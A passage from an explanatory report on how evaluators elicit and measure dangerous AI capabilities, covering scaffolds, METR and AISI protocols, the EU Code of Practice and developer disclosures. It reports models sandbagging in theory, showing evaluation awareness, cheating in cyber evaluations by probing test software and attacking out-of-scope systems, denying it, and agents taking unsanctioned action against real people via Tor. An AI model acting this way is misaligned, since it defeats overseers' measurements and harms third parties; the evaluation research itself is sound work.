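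The ReAct and group scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had chosen beforehand as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

When the map-reduce scaffold split up multiple-choice questions, it usually dropped the answer options, which an evaluator could easily miss. The workers then answered open-ended questions, and the final step turned their replies into a choice.

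In a separate experiment, Gringras gave models the same questions with and without answer options. Without options, safety scores rose by 4.8 points on a bias benchmark and by 19.6 points on a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, scores fell by 9.2 points. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones, so some of the gap may come from the change in scoring method. The early studies of prompt wording had the same problem.

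The missing answer options can't fully explain the map-reduce result, because removing them raised scores on the bias and sycophancy benchmarks, while map-reduce lowered the overall average. Splitting a question may also remove other context that a worker needs, and the last step may turn a reasonable open answer into the wrong choice. On multiple-choice questions, a scaffold that showed every worker the whole question gave 772 acceptable answers out of 1,100, the same as asking directly. For open questions, the totals were 837 and 843.

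The averages also hide opposite effects on different models. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer who had tested only one model could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build much of the testing software, which could have favoured that model, but the map-reduce finding remained when Opus was excluded.

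An evaluator who measures a dangerous capability at 63% with one scaffold and 99% with another can take the higher score as the better guide to what the model can do. But a model may give unbiased answers in one set-up and biased answers in another, so the safety score that matters is the one from the set-up people will use. Gringras therefore argues for testing each configuration separately.

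## What evaluators can claim about a model's dangerous capabilities

Evaluators often want to say that a model can't do something dangerous. Their evidence is usually that they tried hard to get the model to do it and couldn't, so they expect other people to fail too. In November 2024, AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments about cyberattacks.

The inference rests on four assumptions about the people who might misuse the model:

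- Skill: they are no better at elicitation than the evaluators.
- Effort: they won't put in more working time.
- Budget: they won't let the model use more tokens, steps or money.
- Time: nobody will find a much better technique while the model is in use.

The assumption about effort can fail even when each outsider does very little. Five evaluators working for 20 days put in 100 person-days, while 2,000 hobbyists who each spend one day on the same model put in 2,000. Most of the hobbyists will repeat each other's ideas, but only one has to find a method that works and post it online.

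An evaluator can also miss a capability by chance. If a model fails a task in all 50 of an evaluator's runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker without a better prompt would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 50 independent attempts.

### Human attackers and models that hold back

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a capability evaluation as a way to put an upper limit on the harm a model could do in a particular deployment. It has four steps:

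1. Choose a measure of harm, such as the number of backdoors (hidden security flaws) a model inserts into a company's code each month.
2. Build a similar or easier task that is safe to test.
3. Elicit the best performance the model can reach on that task.
4. Use the result to estimate a limit on the real harm.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, distinguishes two purposes that elicitation can serve in the third step. One is human-bounding elicitation, which sets an upper bound on what a person could get out of the model by prompting it, building a scaffold or fine-tuning it. Evaluators use a red team, a group that plays the attackers, and the result holds if the red team has at least as much skill and labour as the real attackers. For example, 100 full-time contractors probably outmatch all the lone terrorists who might try to use a model. The contractors can't match the world's machine-learning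 researchers, but they can use whatever those researchers publish.

Evaluators use generalization-bounding elicitation to put an upper bound on what a model might do if something in its ordinary inputs sets off dangerous behaviour, even when no user wants that behaviour. Comparing the red team with human attackers doesn't help here, because evaluators need to know whether the model does worse in the test than in use. It might recognise the test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. It might also habitually avoid harmful tasks, or imitate what a human would write when it could do better.

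Prompting can be enough for this second purpose if evaluators have a "helpful-only" model, a version that its developer trained to carry out any request. In the argument Redwood Research sets out, evaluators list the reasons the model might underperform, then argue that helpful-only training removes most of them. For instance, a model that avoids harmful tasks will also avoid some of those in its training, and the training will correct it. Sandbagging is harder to rule out, because a model could do it only on a few important tests and never in training.

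Evaluators can look for three kinds of evidence against sandbagging: the model can't work out how to sandbag, its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and it does worse on hard problems than on easy ones. Redwood Research thought that models at the time were incapable of targeted sandbagging, so prompting a helpful-only model would be enough.

That judgement needs rechecking for each generation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked its awareness of being tested to a choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audits examined conduct rather than dangerous skills, so they are not evidence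 of sandbagging, but they make it harder to argue that a model couldn't tell it was being tested.

If evaluators can't rule out sandbagging, they need to fine-tune the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. The earlier experiments with hidden abilities showed that fine-tuning can recover abilities that prompting misses, but it also has limits. Redwood Research gives a hypothetical example of ten dangerous tasks, with five used for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags only on colluding with other AI systems, and that task is in the test set, training won't correct the sandbagging.

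Human demonstrations can also teach a model a worse method than its own. On one set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants, so an agent trained to copy those people might do worse. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem, but a model could hold back by never trying the strategies that would earn a reward.

Real attackers' access to the model also matters. METR's guidelines, described below, cover the case where a model's weights are public or stolen, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune them.

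| What evaluators are worried about | Minimum elicitation |
|---|---|
| Outsiders who can only send prompts | Expert prompting and scaffolding, with safeguards off |
| Outsiders who can fine-tune the model or have its weights | The same, plus fine-tuning |
| A model that may hold back in tests | Fine-tuning, unless there is good evidence against sandbagging |

### METR's guidelines

METR published its elicitation guidelines in March 2024 as part of a working draft numbered 0.1, and seems not to have issued a newer version. They are meant to estimate what a model could do after moderate further effort, without making the evaluator carry out all of that effort. METR recommends the following steps:

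1. Do basic elicitation. Fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal. Give it the best available scaffold, with at least room to reason, a command line and a way to manage long tasks. If there are several versions, use the one that performs best.
2. Run the model on a development suite, a set of tasks for practice. Find the main causes of failure and try to fix them. Stop after fixing every easy problem and dealing with either all the other major causes or the five biggest.
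3. Run the model on a separate test suite.
4. Sort the failures that remain by how easily someone could fix them.
5. Check for warning signs, and try the whole procedure on a model whose abilities are already known.
6. Write a report that explains each failure.

The fourth step has the most effect on the score. METR sorts failures into three types:

| Type of failure | Example | What to do about it on the test suite |
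|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or gives up with most of its budget left | Fix it and continue or rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after trying to fix such problems on the development suite |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development suite and then leave it |

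A failure is probably spurious if an attentive person with no knowledge of the subject could notice and correct it. Bugs in the scaffold always count as spurious.

Suppose a model completes 10 of 40 test tasks, and six of its 30 failures are refusals. Its raw score is 25%. If the evaluator counts the refusals as successes, the score is 40%. If the evaluator instead gets the model to stop refusing and reruns those six tasks, and it completes two, the score is 30%. Counting refusals as successes is quicker and more cautious, but here it credits the model with the four tasks it failed in the rerun. METR acknowledges that the procedure can overestimate a model in this way. The procedure can also underestimate a model if evaluators mistake an easily fixed weakness for a real limit.

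A much higher score on the development suite than on the test suite is a warning sign, because it suggests that the fixes work only on the development tasks. Frequent failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. Widely varying scores on repeated runs of one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, might also suggest poor elicitation, though the task itself could be ambiguous. Evaluators may be gaming the result if the total score falls after they exclude or rerun some attempts.

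Finally, evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they don't expect another team to do much better. METR suggests checking this later by having another team try. A developer that wanted a low score would then risk that team showing its evaluators had missed something obvious.

METR hopes that a small, experienced team could complete the elicitation within a month. When it published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and it described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

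### The UK protocol

The UK AI Security Institute's protocol dates from July 2025, and the institute had not listed a replacement by late October 2026. It is a checklist for running elicitation experiments and covers how to score the remaining failures in less detail than METR's guidelines do. Researchers following it set a baseline, run a pilot study and keep training data separate from test data. They look for glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also report what didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat it.

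AISI describes current elicitation methods as "often inconsistent and poorly transferable across models and tasks". If so, a low score with the prompts and scaffold that worked best on the last model isn't enough to conclude that a new model is weak. A team's good record with earlier models is also weaker evidence of its skill with the new one.

The experiments that moved prompts between models support AISI's caution for long tasks such as software repair, where o3 gained little from a prompt tuned for o4-mini. Prompts for shorter tasks often worked well on other models. Tests of dangerous cybersecurity capabilities tend to involve long tasks, so the caution seems right for them.

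The July 2026 guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the UK protocol. Evaluators keep tuning items separate from the final ones and also set aside two to five items to explore by hand. They record every change, the reason for it and its effect. But the guide mainly covers automated tests of models, and refers evaluators elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents.

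### Scores that are too high by luck

An evaluator who tries many prompts can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 20% with each of 20 prompts, and the evaluator tries them all on 50 tasks. Each prompt should produce ten successes on average, but chance spreads the results with a standard deviation of

√(50 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 2.8 tasks.

If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 prompts will get about 15.5 successes on average, or 31%. The extra 11 points are luck, because none of the prompts is better than the others. With only five prompts, the best would average about 27%, so the error grows as the evaluator tries more prompts.

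Evaluators therefore need a separate test suite. On new tasks, the winning prompt will average 20% again. The inflation is smaller if the prompts tend to fail on the same tasks, since their scores then differ less. But a separate suite doesn't remove sampling error. A score of 20% on 50 new tasks has a margin of about 11 points either way, and reducing it to 5 points would take about 250 tasks.

### Scores that are too high because the model cheats

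A separate test suite doesn't help if the model gets its score by breaking the rules. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked for cheating sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations. In these tasks, a model has to find a hidden sequence of characters by hacking into a simulated system. AISI defines cheating as going outside the task's scope or doing something the rules forbid. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target and probed the testing software for the answer.

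The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI found no clear tendency for stronger models to cheat more. It used another language model to detect the attempts and warns that this monitor may have missed some.

If every attempt by GPT-5.4 to cheat had worked, gone unnoticed and turned a failure into a success, its measured success rate would have been 14 percentage points too high. AISI reviews transcripts by hand to prevent this and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating affected its published results. Asking the models whether they cheated is not a reliable check, because they didn't consistently admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

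METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often for a useful measurement. METR was estimating the model's time horizon on software tasks at a 50% success rate. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
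| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't treat any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting a cheating run as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been unavailable. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving those runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

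In a cyber evaluation, cheating can also be evidence of the ability that evaluators fear. A model that breaks into the testing software has shown some hacking ability, even though the task didn't call for the break-in.

METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. An instruction to succeed by any means might therefore raise both a model's honest performance and its rate of cheating. An evaluator who compared prompts by score alone could choose the prompt that led to the most cheating.

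Cutting off internet access prevents some cheating, and the International Network recommends it when a task doesn't need the internet. AISI sometimes leaves access on because a capable human attacker would have it, and tests models without developers' cyber filters to measure their underlying abilities. During one such evaluation, on 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor. AISI found that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. To keep a test from doing harm, evaluators may therefore have to make it less realistic, which increases the risk of missing an ability.

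### What developers have agreed to

The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced general-purpose models one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can choose other ways and that the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

Companies that sign the Code agree to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, and to minimise the risk of both under-elicitation and sandbagging. According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers these tests, their evaluators must at least match two things:

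- the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study
- the scaffolds and tools that the model will have in its expected use

The chapter also recommends that evaluators get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and engineers who can fix bugs and refusals that lower the score. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

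Twenty days of elicitation may not be enough to match a determined group. In its rules on protecting models from theft, the Code describes non-state attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. If such a group spent 60 working days eliciting a model, it would put in 600 person-days, six times what five evaluators could in 20 days. The Code doesn't apply this description to elicitation, but the comparison shows how much the effort evaluators need to match depends on which attacker they assume.

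Signatories should also choose qualified evaluators, for example people with a relevant PhD or three years of relevant work. These qualifications are easy to check, but they don't show that someone is good at getting a new model to perform. Signatories could test that skill directly by giving evaluators a password-locked model and measuring how much of its hidden ability they recover.

Developers also set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on tests of the unreleased GPT-6 Astra, it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold. OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached it when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

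### What developers disclose

To judge a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, readers need to know which version the evaluators tested, which prompts and scaffold they used, how large the inference budget was, and how much staff time went into elicitation. But one genuine success is enough to show that a model has the ability.

OpenAI makes this easier kind of claim about Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". That phrase doesn't specify how much the tools cost or how much skill it takes to set them up. AISI's later test of the model on the Zero Energy range supplied one of the missing figures, the cost of a successful attack.

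Readers also need to know which version of a test a score comes from. OpenAI (2026) revised the system card for GPT-6 Astra, its report on the model's safety tests, 19 days after release. It noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it added the model's results on the new versions.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. A low score for Fable on a dangerous task could therefore be due to the safeguards, so it is especially important to know which version was tested. For the previous pair, Anthropic reports cyber results for Mythos 5.1 on several named tests and says that outside testing by METR was consistent with its own assessment. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the card for the 5.2 models also contains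 a METR report on capabilities.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares disclosures by eight developers against the EU Code. It covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all older models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it notes that Anthropic reported flexible token limits in cyber tests. Anthropic also reported results with five attempts allowed for some tests on biological and similar weapons. Readers can learn something about the budget from these details, but they would also need to know the staff time and the prompts to judge how hard the evaluators tried.

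### Whether any test can show that an ability is absent

Failed elicitation never proves that a model lacks an ability, because the next prompt might work. But developers still have to decide whether to release the model, and they can act on a risk without proof either way. In its August announcement, for example, OpenAI treated its failure to rule out a critical ability as a reason to warn the public and prepare stronger protections, before it had confirmed that the ability was there.

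Developers can also leave a safety margin by acting before a measured score reaches the level they consider dangerous. If that level is 50% and they think better elicitation could add 15 points, they should act when the measured score reaches 35%. METR has evaluators declare that their margin is large enough, and signatories of the EU Code include one when they argue that a new model is no riskier than an older one. Choosing the right size is difficult. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, changing the scaffold raised GPT-6 Astra's score by about 60 points at medium effort, far more than most margins would cover.

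An effort curve, which plots the best score on held-out tasks against the work evaluators put in, can help set the margin. Suppose the scores after 5, 10, 20 and 40 staff-days are 12%, 18%, 21% and 22%. Each doubling of effort helps less, so another 40 days would probably add little. If the scores are instead 12%, 18%, 24% and 30%, the next doubling may well bring the score to 36%, so the evaluators can't justifiably say they have found the limit. They can draw the same curve for the inference budget, where AISI's cyber results were still rising at 50 million tokens. A flat curve is weaker evidence than a rising one, though, because it covers only the techniques the evaluators tried.

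Outside testers may think of different techniques, and they have less reason to want a low score. Under the EU Code, signatories also use independent evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or they can't find anyone qualified after an early search. How much outsiders can add depends on their access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a version it called "railfree", along with the model's raw reasoning and instructions for setting up OpenAI's own scaffold.

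METR's independence had limits. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post about the evaluation, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result. METR also relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. It advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

All of these results go out of date because people keep finding better scaffolds and techniques for the same model. Redwood Research therefore suggests treating a long deployment as a series of short periods and repeating the elicitation in each one with the best methods then available. Evaluators also need to repeat it after the model is updated, since the old prompts may not suit the new version.

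Full evaluations are hard to repeat this often. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about two months after Mythos 5.1, so spending 20 business days evaluating each model would take up nearly half the time between releases. Under the EU Code, developers run a full assessment before release and lighter tests at set points, such as after a certain time or when the model gets new tools or a larger inference budget. If the lighter tests show a worrying change, developers can do a deeper assessment.

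Repeated testing protects people only if the developer can act on the results, for example by adding safeguards or restricting access. The developer can do this while the model runs on its secure servers. A developer that publishes the weights can't take them back, so its evaluators have to allow in advance for techniques that nobody has invented. According to AISI, recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.
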